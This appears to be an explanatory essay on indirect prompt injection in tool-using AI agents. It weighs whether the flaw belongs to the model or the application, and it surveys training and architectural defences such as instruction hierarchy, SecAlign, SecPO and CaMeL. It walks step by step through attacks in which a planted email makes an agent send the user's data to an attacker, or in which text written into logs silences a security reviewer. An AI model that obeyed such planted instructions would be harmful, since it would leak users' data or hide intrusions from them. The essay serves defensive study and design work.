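# Whether attacks through agent tools are model vulnerabilities or application vulnerabilities

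## How an attack reaches an agent through its tools

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model alone takes in text and produces text. The application around it consists of the prompts, the tools, the permissions, the approval steps, the interface and the code that carries out the model's requests. Together they can carry out tasks in several steps, such as searching a mailbox, looking something up on the web and sending a reply. An agent that does such work reads a lot of text written by people its user has never met.

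In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker and not for its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. There is little dispute about how the attack works, but there is disagreement about whether the flaw lies in the model or in the application.

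### The email assistant

An assistant that works on its user's mailbox might have three tools: one that reads messages, one that sends them and one that fetches web addresses. Thacker bases his argument in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* on this kind of application because anyone can email the user and the model has to process whatever arrives.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, and the model determines when to call them but "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a structured request, the tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the operation and returns text, the tool result, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's developer guide describes the same sequence. An attack on the email assistant goes through this loop twice.

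1. The attacker sends the user an email. The attacker controls every word of it and needs no password and no access to the application. What the user will ask the assistant to do, and when, is outside the attacker's control.
2. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The user controls this request and nothing that follows from it, unless the application stops to ask. The model issues a tool call to read the inbox, and the application runs it with the user's access rights. The tool result holds the text of the new messages, the attacker's among them.
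3. The application adds the tool result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model. The developer controls this assembly: which text goes in, and how the application labels it. The model supplier, which trained the model long before, has already shaped how the model will respond.
4. The model issues another tool call. This one requests an email to the attacker's address, with the summary as its body. The attacker's words have now influenced the model's output, though nothing has yet happened outside the conversation.
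5. The application executes the call. Here the developer's code has full control, along with any settings that the operator, the party running the assistant for its users, has chosen. The message goes out from the user's own account.
6. The summary arrives in the attacker's inbox, and nobody on the user's side can call it back. The user gets the summary too, and may notice nothing.

The planted instruction can look harmless. In Thacker's versions, it appears a few lines below a friendly greeting, addressed to the assistant and worded as a preference about how to handle the mail. Greshake and colleagues describe how an attacker can also make the text invisible to a human reader, put it inside an image, or plant a short instruction that just makes the model fetch a longer one. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks have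 come to resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories, more than blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions.

The tool that fetches web addresses can also leak the data. If the model requests a page on the attacker's server with the summary appended to the address, the summary ends up in the server's logs. Thacker also describes a leak in which the data leaves without a tool call. The model includes a link to an image with its summary, the user's browser loads the image automatically, and the request for the image delivers the text. The application's developer may not have realized that displaying images can send data.

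Email is an unusually easy way for an attacker to reach an agent. Users of an email assistant ask it about new mail, which would include the attacker's message. An attacker who plants text on a web page or in a large document store can't be sure the agent will find it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for showing what happens after an agent retrieves malicious text without showing that an ordinary query would retrieve it. The same paper cites a real case, EchoLeak, in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data without direct interaction with the user.

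A model supplier can also run part of the application. Anthropic, for example, runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers. A fetch is usually finished before the developer's code receives any record of it, so the developer has no chance to inspect the request before it runs.

### Two places where the attack could have stopped

The attack could have ended when the model read the planted instruction, if the model had treated the email only as material to summarise. It would then have reported that one message contained an odd request, and would not have called a tool to send anything. Suppliers train models to do this. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes work on getting models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and calls the task "a hard, open problem". The problem is hard partly because a model receives the user's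 words and the attacker's in one prompt, with no enforced boundary between them.

The application could also have stopped the attack when it received the request to send. Thacker's remedy is to make the user approve every outgoing message. For web requests, he mentions a narrower rule: the application fetches only addresses the user supplied, not ones the model composed. Neither remedy requires the model to detect the attack, though approval does depend on users reading what they approve. OpenAI's agents often pause for confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase, and the company asks users to check then that the information is appropriate to share.

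How much an application can block depends on the task. Summarising mail doesn't require sending any, so a developer could disable the sending tool during that task without losing anything. That wouldn't work in OpenAI's example, where a user tells an agent to respond to the night's emails and one of them tricks the model into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. The agent has to send replies, so the application must distinguish good replies from bad ones. OpenAI advises users against giving such broad instructions, so the user also has some influence over the outcome.

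Some attacks cause harm without a tool call, so the application has no action to refuse. For example, planted text could lead the model to leave a fraud warning out of a summary. Thacker accepts that in such cases the injection is a vulnerability in its own right. His example is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs can insert text that stops it from raising one, and the only safeguard outside the model would be a person who reviews everything, which defeats the purpose of the system.

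### Injection and jailbreaks

When a user tries to talk a chatbot out of rules set by its supplier or developer, the attack is usually called a jailbreak. A typical jailbreak sets up a fictional scene in which the chatbot has no restrictions. Indirect injection differs in that the user is the victim. OpenAI defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model by getting instructions into the conversation.

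Much of what people seek through jailbreaks is objectionable whoever asks for it, but an attack through a tool can request something a user might legitimately want. For example, a user might well want a summary of their inbox emailed to a colleague or to their own second account. When an attacker requests a similar email, the request is wrong only because of who made it. A model cannot detect that from the content of the action alone, and would have to keep track of which words came from whom.

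The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and its inconsistent use causes some confusion in the literature. Writers have applied it both to text planted by outsiders and to attacks that users type into a chatbot themselves, for instance to extract its hidden instructions. Some cases are borderline because the user unknowingly enters an attack that someone else wrote. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which a user copies text from the attacker's website and pastes it into ChatGPT, unaware that it includes a malicious prompt.

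### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true" account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in its home directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to files in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

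Hardy asks who is to blame. The answer is not obvious, because the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company added the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and the compiler's own directory held other sensitive files besides the billing file. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. His solution was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to write to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

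The email assistant fits the pattern. The attacker cannot send mail from the user's account, but the assistant can, and the planted text supplies the destination much as the customer supplied the file name. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software flaws, describes the confused deputy in *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* as a product that does not "sufficiently preserve the original source of the request" before forwarding it. A tool call loses its source in this way because the application receives a tool name and some arguments, and neither records whose words led to the request.

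Hardy's compiler differs from an agent in one important way. It did what its code specified and never mistook a file name for an instruction, and a redesign could remove the fault. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and that developers can reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it. This seems to locate the vulnerability in the model, but the advice is mostly for people who build applications. They should use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and should not use a language model if the remaining risk is intolerable. Hardy's story also supports both views, because the compiler was confused and its licence allowed that confusion to do damage.

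### Weakness, vulnerability and exploit

The argument also depends on three words that have fixed meanings in security work. A weakness is a type of flaw. The *CWE Glossary*, from MITRE's catalogue of such types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), defines it as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a particular case. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives individual vulnerabilities their public identifiers, defines one in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is the means of attack, and IEEE's *Exploit* applies the term to any code, data or sequence of commands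 that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

In the running example, the exploit is the attacker's email, and the harm is to confidentiality. The vulnerability is harder to place because the definition requires a product, and two could qualify: the model, which its supplier may sell to many developers, and the assistant that one of those developers built with it.

MITRE's catalogue does not settle whether the vulnerability lies in the model or the application. *CWE-1427*, the entry that covers prompt injection, attributes the weakness to how a product constructs its prompts, which is the application's part. But it also lists, as one possible cause, training that fails to account for malicious inputs, which is the model supplier's part. A note for people who classify vulnerabilities adds that indirect injection may have a different weakness at its root. MITRE's glossary uses the term "composite"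 for several weaknesses that must all be present for a vulnerability to arise, so that removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The attack on the email assistant looks much like a composite, but the term does not determine which party should remove a weakness. A November 2026 entry in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, concerns Kiro Web, a hosted development product from Amazon, but only "in combination with agents running specific models", five of which it names.

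Some people locate the flaw in the model, which follows instructions in text it should treat as data. Others locate it in the application, which gives permissions to a component that the application's developers know is unreliable. Thacker takes the second view and roughly estimates that it fits about 95% of cases. The answer affects who has to fix the flaw, what they patch, and how maintainers of public records count vulnerabilities and incidents.

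## Why a model obeys instructions found in a tool result

The email assistant's model generated a request to send a summary to a stranger, though neither the user nor the developer had asked for this. The application had given the model the morning's messages to summarize, and the model followed an instruction in one of them. People who consider this a model vulnerability argue that the fault occurred at that point, whatever the application did next. The strength of their argument depends on why models follow such instructions and how far a supplier can train them not to.

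### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far, and writes a reply by repeating that step. The application sends it a list of messages: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then the user's request, the model's earlier replies and the tool results. A library function joins these into one string, adds markers that show each message's start and role, and turns the string into tokens.

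*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a well-written library prevents text inside a message from ending that message or changing its role. An attacker's email therefore stays inside the tool result in the string the model receives. But the model runs no code that reads the marker labelling the tool result and stops the model from obeying the text after it. The marker is a token like the others, and the model has learned from examples what usually follows it. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a different architecture, notes that an ordinary model also converts words into numbers in the same way whether they belong to an instruction or to data.

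A model might still respect the markers if training had taught it to. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure whether models do. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity which role's marker surrounded a passage. The training data was ordinary web text, with each passage wrapped in the markers of five roles in turn so that the wording could not reveal the answer. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. If the markers governed how a model represents text, the classifier should have classified nearly all of these messages as tool output. Across four models, it still assigned a probability of 76% to 88% to the text being the user's, and never more than 20% to its being tool output.

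The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a secret file while it was summarising a web page, keeping the planted command the same and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the classifier rated the command least like a user's words to 70% when it rated the command most like them. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial models.

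A model can resist a planted command because it recognizes that the command came from a web page, or because the command resembles attacks it met in training. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on resemblance, which works poorly against new attacks. It also affects legitimate requests, since a model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will do so even when the user makes one.

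### Ranking instructions by their source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, was an early attempt to train models to make the missing distinction. It compares the models of the time to a computer that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full system privileges. It proposes that the system prompt should outrank the user and the user should outrank tool results. Under this ranking, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't proceed.

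"The Instruction Hierarchy" trains a model to prioritize higher-ranked instructions, and it builds the training data in two ways. For instructions that fit together, it splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, places the pieces at different ranks, and trains the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To get realistic attacks, the paper rewards a second model when the instructions it inserts into search results mislead the first. The training data treats every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore.

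The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material, using example answers and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training. Resistance to attack improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than web browsing. The model kept its general ability, but it sometimes refused harmless requests and did worse than before on two tests made up of innocent requests that look like attacks or probes.

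OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system and the user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule an exact form. The rule starts with all possible replies and goes down the ranking. At each rank, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy that rank's instructions. If none would remain, it disregards that rank's instructions.

The training tasks are deliberately easy except for the conflict between messages. A high-ranked message might require the word "kiwi" or forbid revealing a PIN, and a short Python program checks whether the reply complied. During training, an attacking model writes the conflicting lower-ranked message and tests its drafts on the current version of the model being trained to resist. The model being trained earns a reward whenever its reply passes the program's check. Using a program matters because a model can learn to get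 high scores from a language model judge without behaving better.

Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score for following the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 tests, and its score on a fixed internal set of prompt injections from 44% to 100%. It also made the model a slightly worse chatbot. Its win rate in conversation against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training set included harmless requests that look forbidden, which prevented a larger loss. When Guo and colleagues left those requests out, the model's helpfulness on safety tests was 61% instead of 77%.

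*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the handful of ranked roles with numbered privilege levels written into the prompt, so that a developer can rank any number of sources. The numbers are themselves text, so the model still has to be trained to follow them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) makes training examples easy to generate by pairing two conflicting text-processing instructions and running a small program for each to produce the right and the wrong answer. Its training set covers conflicts between the system prompt and the user, so it would help with tool results only if the training generalizes to them.

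### Training on injected text

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta have worked on the narrower problem of injected text. Earlier defences of this kind showed a model the right answer to an input that contained an injection. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough, because the model never learned what a wrong answer looked like. Each of its training examples has three parts: an input with a planted instruction in its data, an answer to the real instruction, and an answer to the planted one. Nobody has to write or label these by hand, because a program takes the instruction from one example in a public dataset and pastes it into the data of another.

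The training objective is direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. It minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β·log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the input with the injection, y₊ is the answer to the real instruction, and y₋ is the answer to the planted one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the original. The loss falls as training makes y₊ more likely and y₋ less likely than under the original model. SecAlign reported that hand-written attacks never succeeded against the trained models, attacks refined by automatic search mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the models stayed about as useful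 as before.

The claim about usefulness turned out to be wrong for agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the recipe to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested the defended model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks for agents that use tools. With no attack, the original model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the defended model completed 6.2%. The training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's conversation, the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model returned an empty reply.

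The repaired recipe puts about half of the planted instructions at the start and takes the example answers from the model being trained instead of an old dataset. The agent completed 15.5% of tasks with either change alone and 84.5% with both. That was more than the original model completed, apparently because the training also fixed some faults peculiar to Llama. The success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the largest loss on any of eight usefulness tests was 2.7 percentage points.

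A smaller experiment in the same paper bears on whether a model can learn to treat text as data. The researchers asked the models to paraphrase sentences written as commands. The original model paraphrased 19.8% of them correctly, and the defended model 78.9%.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from fixed collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and their success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

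Researchers have since designed and tested defences with such attackers in mind. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier failures partly to feedback that is too coarse. A model under attack often answers the user's question and also carries out the planted instruction, and a single score for the whole reply cannot separate the good part from the bad. During SecOPD training, the model answers an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model is given the same input without the injection, and scores each token of the answer by how likely the copy would have been to produce it. Tokens that make sense only because of the injection get low scores, so the model learns to stop producing them.

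Peng and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. Adaptive attacks succeeded against the trained model 9.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% for a version trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe. Its average usefulness over seven tests was 88.1%, the same as the original model's. Reinforcement learning with one score per reply did worse on both measures, with 61.2% of attacks succeeding and usefulness falling to 83.1%. But the new method had some odd side effects. In 20 of the 46 mathematics problems that only the original model had solved, the trained model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. It also reasons as if no injection were there, which could defeat a monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of an attack.

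SecPO, by some of the same researchers, identifies a fault in the loss function above. The formula ties the new model to the original model's behaviour on the injected input, which is to obey the injection. SecPO instead computes π₀ on the clean input, so training pulls the new model towards what the original would have done without the attack. The team also strengthened the planted instructions during training, with up to 240 tries per example. On AgentDojo, adaptive attackers allowed 800 attempts per task succeeded on 81.3% of tasks against the original Qwen model, 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version and 8.8% against the SecPO version. Usefulness did not noticeably fall on any of nine benchmarks.

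OpenAI has applied a similar idea at a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained an attacking model against a changing group of defending models, using about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker could alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files. The defenders earned rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they could not maximize their reward by refusing everything. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, which it described in July 2026 as its most robust model to date, though it added that robustness "remains far from solved".

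Peng and colleagues say their result challenges the view that nobody can rely on the model to be secure. It shows that the failures of 2025 were partly failures of training. A rate of 8.8% over 800 attempts is still worrying for a mailbox owner, since sending 800 emails costs almost nothing. They recommend that developers keep restricting what their agents can do. Their method, like SecPO, also depends on developers labelling untrusted text correctly.

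### The comparison with SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in databases and query them in a language called SQL. If a site builds each query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name may be able to read or change other people's records. This is called SQL injection, and MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses lists it as CWE-89.

In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, a reply to Thacker, who attributes most prompt injection flaws to the application, Miessler (2025) bases much of his case on SQL injection. He argues that SQL injection counts as a vulnerability because the database cannot distinguish the structure of a query from the text a user supplied. A language model cannot distinguish instructions from data either, so he concludes that anyone who accepts SQL injection (CWE-89) as a vulnerability should accept prompt injection too.

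He takes seriously the opposing view that prompt injection is a means of delivery, like a hose that carries poison into a garden. The plants are the target, and their susceptibility to the poison is the vulnerability. He answers by comparing the situation to the Pope's. Walking among crowds of strangers makes the Pope vulnerable, even though his office requires it and his guards have to accept the risk. In the same way, a company that wants an agent to read ordinary language has to accept that some of it may contain commands.

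One objection is that closeness to a crowd is only exposure, and the vulnerability would be poor screening or missing bulletproof glass. Miessler replies that people who call the closeness a vulnerability will keep looking for ways to remove it, such as sending a body double or, for models, inventing signed instructions or hardware that separates commands from data. This is a good reason to keep working on the problem, but it is weak support for calling the closeness a vulnerability. His stronger point is that accepting a vulnerability doesn't remove it, just as a company that decides not to repair a known hole in an old server still has the hole.

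Thirteen days later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's warning against the comparison. SQL injection has a complete remedy, the parameterised query. The developer sends the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as SQL. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent, because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Miessler concedes most of this in a note, calling the situation "much worse" than SQL injection for the same reason. He also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him in 2025 that a solution would probably take a fundamental advance in computer science.

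The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. David C also calls prompt injection a vulnerability. He objects to comparing it to SQL injection because the comparison encourages developers to expect a fix or buy a product that claims to stop the attack. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

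Neither argument settles whether the vulnerability belongs to the model. People normally blame SQL injection on the website, whose developer pasted untrusted text into a query, rather than on the database that ran the query. By the same reasoning, the developer who put a stranger's email into a prompt would be at fault, and David C describes prompt injection as a class of application vulnerability.

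But the website's developer could have safely passed the text to the database as a parameter, and didn't. The closest thing a model supplier offers is a separate message role for untrusted text. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to put third-party text in its own message so that the model could tell it from the instructions. If a database sometimes ran text that a developer had correctly passed as a parameter, that would be a bug in the database. A developer who labels an email correctly and then sees the model obey it has much the same complaint, though a weaker one if the supplier has warned that the label may fail, as OpenAI has.

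### Whether a property of every model can be a defect of one

A behavior shared by all language models can still be a flaw, although a supplier might argue that it makes little sense to call any one model defective for it. AT&T's telephone network had a flaw of this kind. Schneier recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that in the 1960s anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop this kind of fraud until it moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. The flaw was in the design of the whole network, so no engineer could have removed it from a single telephone.

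Schneier thinks language models are a harder case, because people want the data to affect what the model does. In one of AgentDojo's tasks, the agent has to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The agent fails if the file doesn't change what it does. But if someone has tampered with the file, a false rent figure may look just like a true one. Even a perfect model could not solve this by ignoring every instruction in a tool result, and the model's responsiveness to data should not be called a defect, because the user relies on it.

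The case for calling a model defective is stronger when a comparable model resists the same attack. The SecPO comparison used three versions of one model that differed only in their training. Adaptive attackers succeeded on about 80% of tasks against two of them and on 8.8% against the third. All three lack an enforced boundary, which fits the definition of a weakness, a type of flaw. The extra failures are specific to the two weaker versions, and their supplier could have prevented them with methods that now exist. On this view, a model can be defective even though every model has the underlying weakness, much as a car can have bad brakes even though every car takes some distance to stop.

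The comparison with brakes is imperfect because brakes have an agreed standard and resistance to injection doesn't. A supplier whose model was as good as any in 2025 would look negligent against the SecPO results, even though the model hadn't changed. Suppliers may also be able to improve resistance more than training alone allows. *ASIDE* changes how the model represents data from the first layer onwards, so the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. Suppliers can add this to an existing model without repeating its original training, and it improved the separation of instructions from data even without any training aimed at safety. The rest of the network still has to learn how to use the difference, so *ASIDE* doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

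Wallace and colleagues, who train models to resist injection, traced these attacks to the model's failure to rank its instructions. Yet their paper also says that prompt injections "do not target the models themselves" but the applications built on them. Both statements can be true, since an attacker may use a fault in the model to reach something valuable in the application. The developer of an email assistant therefore has a chance to protect what is valuable, but some applications offer no such chance.

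### The log reviewer

The clearest example of the model being at fault, which even Thacker concedes, is an agent that reviews security logs. Logs record a lot of text that outsiders choose, such as the user name entered in a failed login. An intruder can use such a field to tell the agent to treat the nearby entries as routine. If the model obeys, no alert appears.

The precautions that would have protected the email assistant do not work here. The reviewer may need only two permissions, to read the logs and to raise alerts, and removing either would prevent it from reporting an intruder. Requiring a person to approve each alert does not help either, because that person never sees an alert the model failed to raise.

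Other applications can fail in the same way. David C describes a recruitment system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in theirs telling the model to approve them for interview. Schneier imagines a traffic camera that overlooks a particular number plate because someone held up a carefully worded sign. In each case, the application uses the model's answer as its developer intended, but the answer is wrong.

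In the SecPO experiments, Chen and colleagues measured this kind of harm on 481 selected test cases in which the planted instruction concerned the same matter as the user's task. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a patient, and the planted instruction is to give a wrong diagnosis that sounds medically plausible. The Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen diagnosed a nonspecific inflammation of the rectum, while the SecPO version gave the correct answer, haemorrhoids. Across all the cases, the attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time against the original model, 55.1% against the Meta-SecAlign version and 12.3% against the SecPO version. Better training of the model therefore prevented most of the harm. However, the planted texts were fixed, and an attacker who kept adjusting them would probably have succeeded more often. Such adjustment is usually possible for an intruder who can write to a log,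 because they can usually write to it again.

A developer can reduce the risk by taking some of the judgement away from the model. Ordinary software can raise alerts on known signs of intrusion whatever the model concludes, and Schneier suggests reading number plates with a narrow system built for that purpose. David C's advice not to use a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable also applies. But where the developer wants the model because it can notice things that fixed rules miss, whether the product works depends on the model's resistance to planted text, which comes mostly from the supplier's training.

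Even complete separation of instructions from data would not make the reviewer safe. Instead of an order, the intruder could write a false statement, such as a claim that an administrator had authorised the night's activity as a test. Separation would not stop this because the statement is data, and a human analyst might believe it too. To avoid being fooled, the reviewer has to consider who could have written the entry and whether the other entries support it, and no permission setting can do that for the model.

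## What the application contributes by granting permissions

Unlike the log reviewer, which does damage by failing to report something, most agents do damage through actions such as sending a message, fetching a page or changing a file. They can take these actions only because a developer gave the model tools for them. People who call the flaw an application vulnerability say it lies in that grant of permission.

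Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, made this argument in November 2025 after changing his mind. He had previously treated prompt injection as a fixable vulnerability in its own right, but now thinks it may be unavoidable. If every model sometimes obeys planted text, developers can't fix that, but they can limit what the model is able to do after it obeys. Thacker calls what the model can do at that point the root cause, and the injection is usually just how the attack is delivered.

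### Three bugs with different fixes

Thacker supports this with the three ways the email assistant leaks data: through an automatically loaded image, outgoing mail and a web request. He had found bugs of all three kinds. The attacker's email is almost the same in each case, and the attacker always asks for a two-factor login code to be included in the summary. The bugs differ in how the summary reaches the attacker, so the developer has to change something different to fix each one.

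To fix the image bug, the developer can make the application ask the user before it loads anything external that the model's output refers to, or set a strict Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The fix for outgoing mail is to have the user approve each message. The web request bug has several fixes. The safest is to give the model no way to make web requests, and the next safest is to ask the user before each one. The third is to fetch only addresses the user supplied, though Thacker says this is becoming more common.

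These repairs are in different parts of the code, and none helps with the other bugs. If a developer makes users approve outgoing mail, the application still leaks summaries through images. Thacker concludes that these are separate vulnerabilities that happen to share a delivery method.

The same facts also support calling these model vulnerabilities, since a model that ignored the attacker's notes would have stopped all three leaks, along with any through a channel the developer hadn't thought of. The choice of root cause depends partly on which fix seems achievable. Thacker's choice has a practical basis, because a developer can stop automatic image loading completely, whatever the model does. Telling the model in the system prompt to ignore commands in emails only makes an attack less likely to succeed. He recommends doing that too, but compares relying on it to a game of whack-a-mole.

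### Permissions that are dangerous together

Thacker's fixes apply the principle of least privilege, a rule of computer security that Saltzer and Schroeder discussed in 1975. Under this rule, a component should have only the permissions it needs for its task. This limits the damage if the component turns out to be faulty or someone else takes control of it, and the rule applies even when there is no reason to think the component is bad.

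Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the combination that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. If an agent lacks any one of the three, the theft fails because there is no private data to steal, the attacker can't give the agent instructions, or the agent can't send the data out.

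A tool that reads email supplies both private data and untrusted content, so an email assistant needs only one more permission, the ability to send data out, to have the full set. Willison's other example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read issues that anyone can file in public projects, read the user's private code, and propose changes to a project in a way that revealed what it had read. Each of these abilities is useful, and a developer who reviewed them one at a time might have approved them all.

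Vendors have usually responded to such reports by blocking the route through which data leaves. That doesn't help users who assemble an agent from tools by different makers, since no vendor chose the combination. One tool may read private files and another may fetch web pages, both working as designed, and the vulnerability appears only when a user connects them to the same model. In that case, the user built the application at fault.

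The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no secrets to leak may still delete files or pay a false invoice. Removing tools can also make an agent much less useful. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence from the AgentDojo benchmark that filters the tools available to the agent. No attack succeeded in 576 runs, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without the filter. Only 4.3% of the attacks succeeded even with no defence, so the filter had few to prevent.

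### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets the agent keep its tools but controls which data can reach them. It builds on Willison's 2023 two-model design. In that design, a privileged model plans the work and can request tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains a flaw that the DeepMind team found in his design and how CaMeL addresses it.

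The team's example is a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are both in the meeting notes. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
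address = ask_quarantined("Where does Bob get email?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. The program determines which tools the agent can use, and in what order, before any planted text enters the system. If the notes contain an order to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return text, and no line of the program deletes anything. The attack on the email assistant also fails because a plan for summarising mail has no line that sends mail.

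The fixed plan does not protect Bob's document, however. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program will follow its plan and send the document there. The two-model design had this flaw. CaMeL addresses it by labeling every value with where it came from and who may read it, and by carrying the labels along as the program computes new values from old ones.

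Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rule for combining labels. If the program derives a value z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔, the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A value derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Where a label lists the people who may read something, the join keeps only those on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read x, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read y, then only Bob and Carol may read z.

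Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy for that tool. In Willison's example, the policy allows an email only if the recipient's address is trusted. Bob's address came from the notes, which other people can edit, so it is labeled untrusted, and the application refuses to send the email or asks the user. Kolluri and colleagues describe another policy that allows data to leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. The interpreter never has to judge whether a piece of text looks like an attack. The labels also record where each part of a request came from, information the confused deputy lacked.

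### What the protection costs

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which a planted instruction interferes with one of those tasks. The DeepMind team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on it again, alongside several other defences, including their own. This table gives their results with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model.

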